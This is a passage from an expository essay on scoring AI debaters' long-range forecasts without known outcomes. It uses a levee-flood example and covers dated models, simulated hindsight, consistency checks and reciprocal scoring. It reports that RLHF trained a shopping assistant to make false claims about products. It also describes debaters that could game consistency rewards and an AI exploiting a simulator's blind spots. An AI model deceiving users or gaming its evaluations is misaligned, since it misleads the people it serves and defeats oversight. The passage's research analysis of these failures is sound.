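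A designer with 2,400 similar levees could do it in one year. But the calculation also ignores much of what the debaters disagree about. B worries that the old clay will weaken, making the risk far higher in year eighteen than in year one, so B would expect a quiet first year.

The other possibility is to trust the debater with the better record on short questions of all kinds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly a test of this idea. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, who forecast both near-term events and humanity's long-run risks. (They also spent months trying to change one another's minds, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side moved the other much.)

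By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them, and that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

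The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's accuracy over the first three years with their estimates of several risks over the rest of the century. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result compares short-run accuracy with the size of people's long-run estimates, because nobody can know yet how accurate those estimates are. It is therefore weak evidence about whether good short-run forecasters are also better at long-run forecasts. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, the good forecasters all say between 3% and 7%, the bad ones say anything from 0% to 10%, and both groups average 5%. The correlation is then zero, even though the good forecasters are much closer to the truth.

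The test was also weak. Even with all 169 people included, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck in the short-run scores and the small differences in skill among participants both make a real relationship harder to detect. If half the variation in those scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only 0.14.

The null result does mean that the authority can't look up who forecast well from 2022 to 2025 and use their answers to find the right long-run estimate, because the accurate forecasters did not lean towards one answer. Tetlock's nuclear forecasts have the same problem. The proliferation experts had the better record over 25 years, but they gave nearly the same chance of nuclear war as the others did, 29% against 30% within 50 years and 40% against 42% within 100 years.

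Short-term questions may also reward debaters for assuming that nothing unusual will happen. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Over three years, most unlikely events don't happen and most trends continue. A debater who always denied that anything would go wrong could therefore build a good record and still be no help in predicting a rare disaster such as a flood.

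Tetlock's study gives one hint in favour of short records. Accuracy fell more slowly with time on proliferation, where expertise had already helped at short range, than on borders, where it had not. This suggests that the authority could at least learn which kinds of question are worth a long-range forecast, though the comparison covers only two topics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but still lists extending track records to long-range questions as an open problem. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next batch of the tournament's questions resolves.

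### Models that stop at an old date

A designer can also test a model's forecasts on events that have already happened. If a model's training data ended in 2006, the designer could ask it about the next twenty years and score the answers immediately.

Modern models know too much about past events for this. Their search results can be filtered, and Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) reduced the leakage in retrieved pages to 1.37% in *OracleProto*. Knowledge from training is harder to remove, and earlier studies that Ma and colleagues cite found that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the larger modern open models can recall past economic outcomes when given a date, but that economic data contain too few observations for a comparison of forecasts to show much about whether memory helped. The cleanest solution is to train a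 new model only on old text.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with English texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them books from Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and other traces of later handling. Teaching the model to follow instructions could also have introduced modern knowledge and phrasing if the example answers were written today. So they trained it only on answers whose words came from a passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

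To check whether information from after the cutoff had leaked into the model, Luo and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The model gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the cutoff, while a modern model's probabilities stayed comparatively flat across the centuries. This measure is close to the log score, but it uses the probability of a text instead of an event. A high probability may therefore mean only that the wording is familiar, so the test does not yet measure foresight.

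Leaks are hard to avoid. Luo and colleagues mention another historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, that could name the US president in 1936. Keeping the cutoff clean also makes the model weaker. The 1913 model scored 27.9% on a set of hard science questions, where guessing would score about 25% because most questions have four options. A modern model with just over half as many parameters scored 51.6%.

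Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, instead built twelve small models, with a training cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to measure how much hindsight inflates apparent forecasting skill. The models labelled about 61,000 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When a model trained only on earlier text rated each year's headlines, a rise of one standard deviation in its rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. Hindsight made the 2024 model look about a sixth better, although it was no better at forecasting.

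To score a twenty-year forecast now, rather than a one-day forecast, a designer needs a model with a training cutoff of 2006 or earlier. The earlier the cutoff, the less text the model has to learn from. A good result for such a model would also be weak evidence about A and B, which are different systems working in a different period.

Dated models could be used to test the debate procedure itself. Two copies of a 1913 model could argue about Europe in 1933 before a judge from 1913, and the designer could count how often the judge sided with the better forecast. That would be direct evidence on whether debate helps with questions about events two decades ahead, which no experiment on stories or mathematics can provide. But the test needs models that can argue competently, and a model that does little better than guessing on science questions probably can't.

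### Replaying real events

Over shorter periods, a designer can get the same effect with a current model by replaying news from after its training ended. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) built eight tasks this way in *ReLiveGym*. AI agents worked through several weeks of real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from after 1 March 2026. A simulated clock controlled what each agent could see and moved forward only when the agent chose to wait.

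In two of the tasks, the outcome became visible within hours of simulated time, so an agent could learn from it. One task was to raise an alarm before news moved the price in a prediction market, and the other was to pick Reddit posts that would become popular. Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using this feedback. In the first, they gave the agent a daily summary of its past calls and their outcomes. In the second, they started three agents at once, acted each day only on the calls of the best performer so far, and dropped the weaker ones early.

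Running three agents improved the popularity scores in all six combinations of model and timing method that Jin and colleagues tried, at about 1.6 times the cost. With one model the score rose from 43.3 to 49.2 out of 100, and with another from 23.9 to 32.1. The daily summary helped in five of the six combinations. Neither method helped consistently with the news alarms. They made only three to six runs of each combination, and the scores often varied by ten points or more between runs, so the individual gains are uncertain.

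Picking the best agent worked because agents tended to settle on a strategy at the start and stick to it even when it was bad. One agent that checked for new posts every twelve hours scored 5.5, while runs of the same model that checked every six hours scored about 38. The feedback was more useful for throwing out bad agents than for teaching them. But checking more often didn't always help. On a forecasting task, agents that woke up on a fixed schedule kept pushing their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and were often confidently wrong.

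A designer could put several debaters through a replay like this and keep the best forecasters. The outcomes are real, which is a great advantage, but they all arrive within hours or weeks. A twenty-year replay would again need a model whose training data ended in 2006. A replay also runs the same way whatever the agent does. It contains only the floods that happened under the levee plans people adopted, so it can't show what would have happened under the AI's new plan.

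### Simulated hindsight

A simulator can predict the outcome of a plan that nobody has tried. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to fix a flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Someone who rates advice right after getting it has to guess how it will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess, so training may teach it to make people hopeful instead of helping them.

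The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see what each television offers. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant at the end of the conversation. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the customer first decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the customer then rates the assistant. During training, a large language model also played the customer.

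Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. An unsuitable product counted as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable product counted as up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. In one experiment, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with simulated hindsight led to lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but a higher real value, at 0.18.

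Two hundred people then tried assistants of both kinds. Straight after the conversation, they rated them about equally, with 3.74 out of 5 for the RLHF assistant and 3.69 for the RLHS assistant. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the RLHF assistant's rating dropped to 2.65, while the RLHS assistant's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the RLHF assistant and 23% with the RLHS assistant.

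The theory behind this compares two expected values. Let U(s) be how well things go for the user if the world is in state s.

Foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the simulator

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but this can't raise the hindsight value as long as the simulator never sees the conversation. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's model of the world, even if that model is partly wrong.

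They also prove a result about how much of the future the evaluator has to see. If each year counts for γ times as much as the year before, then stopping after N years misjudges the difference between two options by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst that a single year can bring. The error shrinks exponentially with N, but not fast when γ is near 1. For a levee with γ = 0.95, seeing one year of consequences can leave out up to 90% of what is at stake. Seeing twenty years can still leave out 34%.

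In the flood debate, the authority would read the arguments and watch several simulated twenty-year runs under the new plan before choosing a winner. That should make it harder for A to win by sounding reassuring. The authority still could not tell whether 5% is right, because nobody has checked the simulator's own forecasts. The bound covers only the years that the simulation leaves out, so any errors in the simulated years would add to it.

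If the designer rewards debaters on simulated outcomes, a proper score such as the Brier score gives them a reason to report the simulator's probabilities. If the valley floods in 10% of simulated runs, A and B will both learn to say 10%, whatever the real chance of a flood is. The authority might then mistake their agreement for evidence about the real river.

Liang and colleagues tested a worse simulator, replacing the large model with the assistant's own, much smaller one, and the real value to customers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, but their simulator only had to judge whether a television met the customer's requirement, which the product description largely settled. A flood simulator has to predict how old clay will behave in storms that haven't happened, which is what A and B disagree about. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough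 where causes interact over a long period.

Keeping the conversation from the simulator prevents the AI from influencing its predictions through flattery, but the AI can still recommend plans for which the simulator predicts overly good outcomes. Suppose the simulator leaves out the damage that burrowing animals do to levees. A plan to save money by ending burrow inspections will then seem to have no drawbacks, and an AI trained on simulated outcomes will learn to propose such plans, even if it never lies.

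The authority can test the simulator by giving it old weather records and checking whether it predicts floods in the valleys and years where they happened. A simulator that fails this test is not worth using. Passing gives the authority some reason to trust it for rivers and levees like those in the records, but the oldest stretch of this levee will soon be older than any levee in those records.

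## Checking forecasts against each other for consistency

The authority can also test a debater with a consistency check, which requires no outcomes or old records. The authority asks the debater several related questions and sees whether the answers contradict each other.

### Why inconsistent forecasts lose bets

Suppose again that B gives a 25% chance of a serious flood within ten years and a 20% chance within twenty. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and suppose B must buy or sell at those prices. A bettor sells B a ten-year ticket for 25 cents, buys a twenty-year ticket from B for 20 cents, and keeps the 5-cent difference. If a flood comes in the first ten years, both tickets pay and the payments cancel out. If the first flood comes in the second ten, only the bettor's ticket pays. If no flood comes, neither ticket pays. The bettor gains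 at least 5 cents in every case, and a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss, as this one does for B, is called a Dutch book.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can find a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the prices. If one distribution does fit, every ticket is worth its price on average, so any combination of bets breaks even on average and can't win in every outcome. If none fits, the theorem guarantees that some combination of bets wins in every outcome.

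Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is by the size of the guaranteed profit. If the bettor can stake $1 in total, the profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one forecast moves. For B the profit is 2.5 cents, because B could move both answers to 22.5%. In a less obvious case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall in a share price, 38.33% of a small rise, and 81.67% of one or the other. A bettor who staked a third of a dollar on each of three bets would have been guaranteed a profit of 1.1 cents.

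### Finding an error without knowing the answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking an AI system's answers against each other when examiners can't judge them individually. If the true answers to several questions must satisfy a known logical relation and the system's answers violate it, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the examiner can't tell which. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage.

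An examiner can check a system's consistency while knowing far less than the system does. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a board has no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating it doesn't change the game. Neither does swapping the two players' positions. Yet changes like these shifted Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. Such large failures were rare, but a beginner could recognise them.

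Language models failed much more often when they forecast events. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs. On a harder check, which compared conditional probabilities in both directions, it was seriously inconsistent in 58.8% of cases.

### Ten checks for a flood forecast

Paleka and Tramèr then worked with a larger team on ten checks for forecasters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had a language model write the related questions and put each one to the forecaster separately. In the flood debate, the authority might ask about a severe storm as well as a flood, both within twenty years. These answers from B would pass all ten checks:

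| Check | Rule | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Flood 20%, no flood 80% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 20% for a flood "before 2047" and "by the end of 2046" |
| Consequence | An event can't be likelier than something it guarantees | Flood within ten years 8%, within twenty 20% |
| And | "Both" is no likelier than either event alone, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | Storm 25%, flood 20%, both 12.5% |
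| Or | "Either" is at least as likely as each event, and no likelier than their sum | Storm or flood 32.5% |
| And-or | The two events add up to the same total as "both" and "either" | 25% + 20% = 12.5% + 32.5% |
| But | "Either" equals the first event plus the second without the first | 25% + 7.5% = 32.5% |
| Conditional | The first event, times the second given the first, equals "both" | 25% × 50% = 12.5% |
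| Double conditional | The same rule for three events, here adding a breach in the oldest stretch | 25% × 50% × 80% = 10% |
| Expected evidence | A forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts with and without some other event | 25% × 50% + 75% × 10% = 20% |

The negation and consequence checks catch plain contradictions, such as B's forecasts of 25% within ten years and 20% within twenty. The conditional and expected-evidence checks can catch less obvious ones, because they compare a forecast with the reasons for it. Suppose A says a flood has a 5% chance, a severe storm has a 25% chance, and a severe storm would cause a flood 40% of the time. Severe storms alone would then give a flood a 10% chance, so A can't keep all three numbers.

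### Measuring a contradiction

A model may answer the same question with 48% one day and 50% the next, which is too small a contradiction to justify discarding it. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of a contradiction, using a market that pays traders by the log score. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p receives ln p − ln a if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit a trader can guarantee when the forecaster's answers are the opening prices.

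Suppose the forecaster gives an event the probability a and its opposite the probability b. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, and earns

2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if the event happens, and

2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

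profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For answers of 50% and 60%, the sum of the roots is √0.20 + √0.30 ≈ 0.995, and the profit is about 0.01. For 60% and 60%, the profit is about 0.04, so doubling the answers' combined excess over 100% quadruples the profit. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more.

The metric is stricter near certainty. If a debater gives a flood 5% and no flood 85%, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the metric is 0.03. This suits an authority that worries about rare disasters. But B's 25% and 20% score only about 0.004, which is below the cutoff for a failure, although they clearly contradict each other. The cutoff is meant for comparing noisy models over thousands of questions, and a judge looking at one contradiction needn't use it.

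The profit is in units of log score, so it also shows how much score the forecaster lost. The trader's final prices are a consistent set of forecasts that would have scored at least that much better in total, whatever happened, though not necessarily better on each question.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one forecast still gets worse. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent moves both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now five percentage points too high. An authority that cares about one forecast can't assume that making it consistent with others will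 improve it.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written, mostly from news articles. All were about events in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. Most of the model setups answered 5,000 groups of related questions, 500 for each check. Even o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check more than half the time.

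They then compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check (arbitrage metric) | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
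| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues also used a second metric, based on standard deviations, which brought the number of correlations for single checks to forty, only one of them above 0.9. Each correlation came from at most 14 forecasters, so the highest of the forty is probably partly due to luck. The two conditional checks still did well on both sets of questions and both metrics. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because better models are better at both tasks. But general ability doesn't seem to explain everything, because the models' error rates on a broad knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38.

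Newer models show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including several from 2026, about next-day share prices, and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy. Some of these models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. The models also differed far more in consistency than in Brier score. The least consistent model was about a hundred times as exploitable as the most consistent, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

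The authority can't learn which of one debater's answers to doubt by comparing models. Potash (2026) studied this problem in *Latent Coherence*, using invented cases with known probabilities. In one kind of case, Potash gave a model an inspection log for a pump and asked, in separate conversations, for the chance that the pump would soon fail, the chance of each possible fault, and the chance of failure given each fault. Potash then used the expected-evidence rule to combine the last two sets of answers into a second estimate of the chance of failure.

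The direct answer and the estimate built from parts differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by more for the other five models. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, since two estimates of the same thing can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. When the gap was large, the estimate built from parts was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer was usually closer for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

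All of these tests used short-range forecasts or invented cases. For longer ranges, Paleka and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,000 checks, built from 900 questions that resolve by the start of 2028. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o, the only model they ran on it, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones, but only 7% of the consequence checks. The benchmark measures only consistency until the questions resolve, when researchers can find out whether the models that were more consistent in advance were also more accurate over three years.

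Andrews and Sarkar also checked the consistency of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of share-price movements on single days two, five and ten years away. Inconsistency was three to four times as high as for the next day, but about the same at ten years as at two.

### Making a forecaster consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, a designer might hope to improve a forecaster by repairing its contradictions. Paleka and colleagues built one that does this, called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model the original question and related ones, works out the prices that the trader in the arbitrage metric would choose, and returns the new price for the original question. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini for up to four rounds. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds, where lower is better throughout:

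| | Unpatched | Patched on negation | Patched on paraphrase | Patched on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase violation | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Expected-evidence violation | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Conditional violation | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
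| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each patch improved results on the check it targeted. The negation patch cut failures on the negation check from 43% to 9%, but it more than doubled the average violation on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Patching both negation and paraphrase also worsened the Brier score, to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues concluded that patching did not reliably improve accuracy or results on unpatched checks.

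The other two patches did better than that conclusion suggests. Both improved the Brier score, and the expected-evidence patch improved results on all ten checks. But each patch also averages information from several answers, which can improve a forecast by itself. For example, Yuan and colleagues lowered a newer forecaster's Brier score by 6.6% just by asking each question ten times and averaging the answers.

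Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar problem with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Yuan and colleagues had more success in 2026 with a method that also reads the forecaster's reasoning. Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search, and they compared several ways of reconciling its answers on groups of about seven related questions:

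| Method | Change in Brier score | Contradictions left |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | 2.8% better | None |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the answers | 4.0% worse | None |
| Train a smaller model to reconcile them, using the reasoning and past outcomes | 9.3% better | 10–18% of the original amount |
| The same training without a penalty for contradictions | 9.7% better | About half or more |

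The first two methods both produced perfectly consistent forecasts, yet one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The penalty for contradictions made the trained model much more consistent but no more accurate (the difference between 9.3% and 9.7% was far from significant). When Yuan and colleagues hid the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A designer can therefore train for consistency without losing accuracy, but this model learned to be accurate from resolved outcomes, which are unavailable for the twenty-year flood.

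Training a model on outcomes can also make its forecasts more consistent as a side effect, as it did for the small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on news events. But training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily make its forecasts more accurate.

### A forecaster that is consistent and wrong

Suppose A writes down 1,000 imaginary futures for the river. A severe storm comes in 250 of them, and 35 of those storms cause a serious flood. Another 15 futures have a flood without a severe storm. A answers every question by counting. The chance of a flood is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Given a severe storm it is 35 in 250, or 14%, and without one it is 15 in 750, or 2%. The expected-evidence check then works out exactly:

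25% × 14% + 75% × 2% = 5%

Counts from a single list can't contradict each other, so A passes all ten checks and any others B could invent, and the arbitrage metric is zero. But A made up the list, and the true chance of a flood may be 20%. B can make up another list with 200 floods and be just as consistent. The authority then can't use the checks to choose between the lists.

Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other, but they are useless.

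A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten consistency checks, including negation and expected evidence. It fails only the "but" check and the two conditional checks, which would need 50% × 50% to equal 50%. On the news questions, these three checks were the most closely related to accuracy. They may be more informative because vague answers near 50% don't pass them.

The correlations come from models that nobody had trained to pass the checks. Such a model gives consistent answers mostly because it uses the same knowledge of the world for each question. If a designer rewards consistency directly, the model can get the reward without learning anything about the events it forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn of this risk, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it.

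In a debate, A also wants to get the authority to approve the plan. If the designer rewards A both for winning and for passing checks, A can choose the flood probability most likely to win and then fit the other numbers to it. Consistency then depends on how carefully A prepared its case, and an honest debater who works out each answer from scratch could look worse than a dishonest one with a prepared list.

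Asking each question in a separate conversation makes it harder for a model to adjust its answers to fit together, because it can't see the others. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 share-price questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared, presumably because it could make the numbers add up. But separate conversations don't help against a model that has learned a false picture of the river and uses it every time.

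### How an opponent could look for contradictions

An authority that asks ten standard questions will miss most contradictions, and a debater can prepare for those questions. The opposing debater has a reason to look harder for contradictions. Once A has committed to a forecast of 5%, B could choose related questions, and the authority could put each one to a fresh copy of A that isn't told why B chose it. The designer could reward B according to the size of any contradiction this reveals.

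A targeted search can find many more inconsistencies than a random one. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered chess positions to make Leela's evaluations disagree. For the strongest version of Leela they searched, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random positions did. Paleka and colleagues suggest training forecasters against an opponent that looks for consistency checks they will fail.

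This suits debate because the judge can check the logic even when nobody can check the forecast. If B claims that one event guarantees another, A might point out that a storm can flood a hundred homes through the drains without river water crossing the levee, so the second question is not about the same kind of flood. The authority can settle this by reading the definitions. Automated systems already do such work fairly well. Yuan and colleagues found no mistakes when they reviewed 150 groups of questions that a language model had approved as logically related.

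B could also find contradictions that mean very little. If each question has a 1% chance of producing an apparent contradiction by luck, 300 questions will produce at least one about 95% of the time. The authority should therefore see how many questions B tried, and let A search B's forecasts with the same budget.

It should also repeat a suspicious question in different words. Potash did this and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging its answers across several wordings would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps more often stayed in the same direction.

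The authority should word the questions itself, because irrelevant remarks can create contradictions. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less consistent. If B could add such remarks, B would be testing how easily A gets distracted.

### What a failed check tells the judge

Suppose B's search finds A's three earlier forecasts: 5% for a flood, 25% for a severe storm, and 40% for a flood if the storm comes. The authority can conclude that at least one of them is wrong, but not that the flood forecast is the wrong one or that B's 20% is right. Potash's results give the authority some reason to trust A's answers on this subject less, but those results come from invented cases and models not trained to debate.

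The authority can learn more by asking A to resolve the contradiction. A could raise its estimate of the chance of a flood to at least 10%, which concedes part of B's case. Otherwise A must lower its estimate of the chance of a severe storm to 12.5% or less, lower its estimate of the chance that such a storm causes a flood to 20% or less, or lower both by smaller amounts.

The storm figure is the easiest to examine. A 25% chance in twenty years means about one such storm every seventy years, which the authority can compare with rainfall records from many places. If the records support 25%, A can keep the 5% forecast only by claiming that the levee would hold in at least four out of five severe storms. The authority can't check that claim, because it depends on the old clay, but A now has to defend it openly, and B can attack it with evidence about the clay.

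## Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

Consistency checks compare a debater's forecasts with one another. A designer can also compare them with other people's forecasts and reward the debater for coming close, a method economists call peer prediction. Neither method requires knowing the outcome. But with peer prediction, forecasters may learn to agree with each other without learning anything about the river.

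### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for questions that nobody can ever grade. For the levee, the authority would recruit perhaps two dozen people with good forecasting records, split them at random into two groups and keep the groups apart. People in the same group can share evidence and argue. Each person then submits a forecast and earns more the smaller the squared distance between that forecast and the other group's median. The authority can pay everyone the same day.

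If the forecasters expect the other group to be skilled and to try hard, their best guess about its median is their best guess about the flood. But they could settle on a worse answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, find 100 million in a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise. If Anna and Bob are going to say 0, Charlie can win only by saying 0 too. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million, so each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. The organiser doesn't know which answer is the careful one, so they can't forbid the lazy ones.

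Now suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and the other two know it. Anna will say 500 million whatever they do, so 0 and 100 million can no longer win. Bob and Charlie then have to do the modelling too, provided the prize is worth the effort and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number. They don't need to know which of the others is careful.

This argument depends on the prize requiring everyone to give the same answer. If forecasters are instead paid by how close they are to the group's median, one person like Anna can't change which answer pays best. If eleven people in a group of twelve say 0 and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 0, so 0 still pays best. The organiser then needs most of the group to act in good faith, which is why Karger and colleagues want forecasters with strong records who value their reputations.

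They also give a mathematical model of the incentives. Let θ be the best possible forecast, f the forecast someone submits, f̄ the average forecast, and C(e) the cost of putting in effort e. The forecaster's payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake. More effort gives better evidence about θ. In this model, forecasters report what their evidence suggests, and a larger prize makes them work harder.

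In the model, α must be above zero, even if only slightly. Suppose everyone else adds ten percentage points to their honest forecasts. A forecaster with α equal to π would add only five, and if everyone responds this way, the exaggeration keeps halving until it disappears. With α at zero, the forecaster adds the full ten, so the exaggeration persists.

Forecasters also have a reason to give too little weight to facts that the other group may not know. Suppose both groups start at 5%, and one forecaster learns that a contractor used poor clay, which raises that forecaster's honest estimate to 20%. If the other group has a 40% chance of learning about the clay, its expected median is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%, so a forecast of 11% has the best expected score. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering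 a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This approach helps with facts that anyone could find by searching, but not with something only the contractor knows.

### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that resolved within weeks, so they could check the forecasts. In June 2021 they recruited people online and excluded those who rushed or failed simple checks, which left 1,284. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India.

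One group heard that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. Another heard that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won.

| | Scored on outcomes | Scored against the panel | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 423 | 428 | 433 |
| Median error, main measure | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
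| Median error, secondary measure | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| Median minutes spent | 41 | 44 | 37 |

Errors are scaled so that the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and lower is better. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasts raise its average. The main measure used only each person's middle estimate. The two scored groups were nearly equal on it (p = 0.40), and both were clearly better than the control group.

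The secondary measure used five numbers from each person, ranging from a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The people scored against the panel did significantly worse on this measure than those scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). But it adds up the squared errors of all five numbers, so it penalises anyone who honestly gives a wide range. The people scored on outcomes gave narrower typical ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

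Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out a more serious limitation, which is that the participants were predicting superforecasters rather than a group like their own. The researchers scored the superforecasters on the real outcomes, so the panel had the usual reason to be accurate, and participants could reasonably assume that it knew more than they did. The study is therefore good evidence that people will work about as hard to match an accurate panel as to match reality, but it is no evidence that two groups scored only against each other will stay accurate, which the authority would need for a twenty-year flood.

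### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

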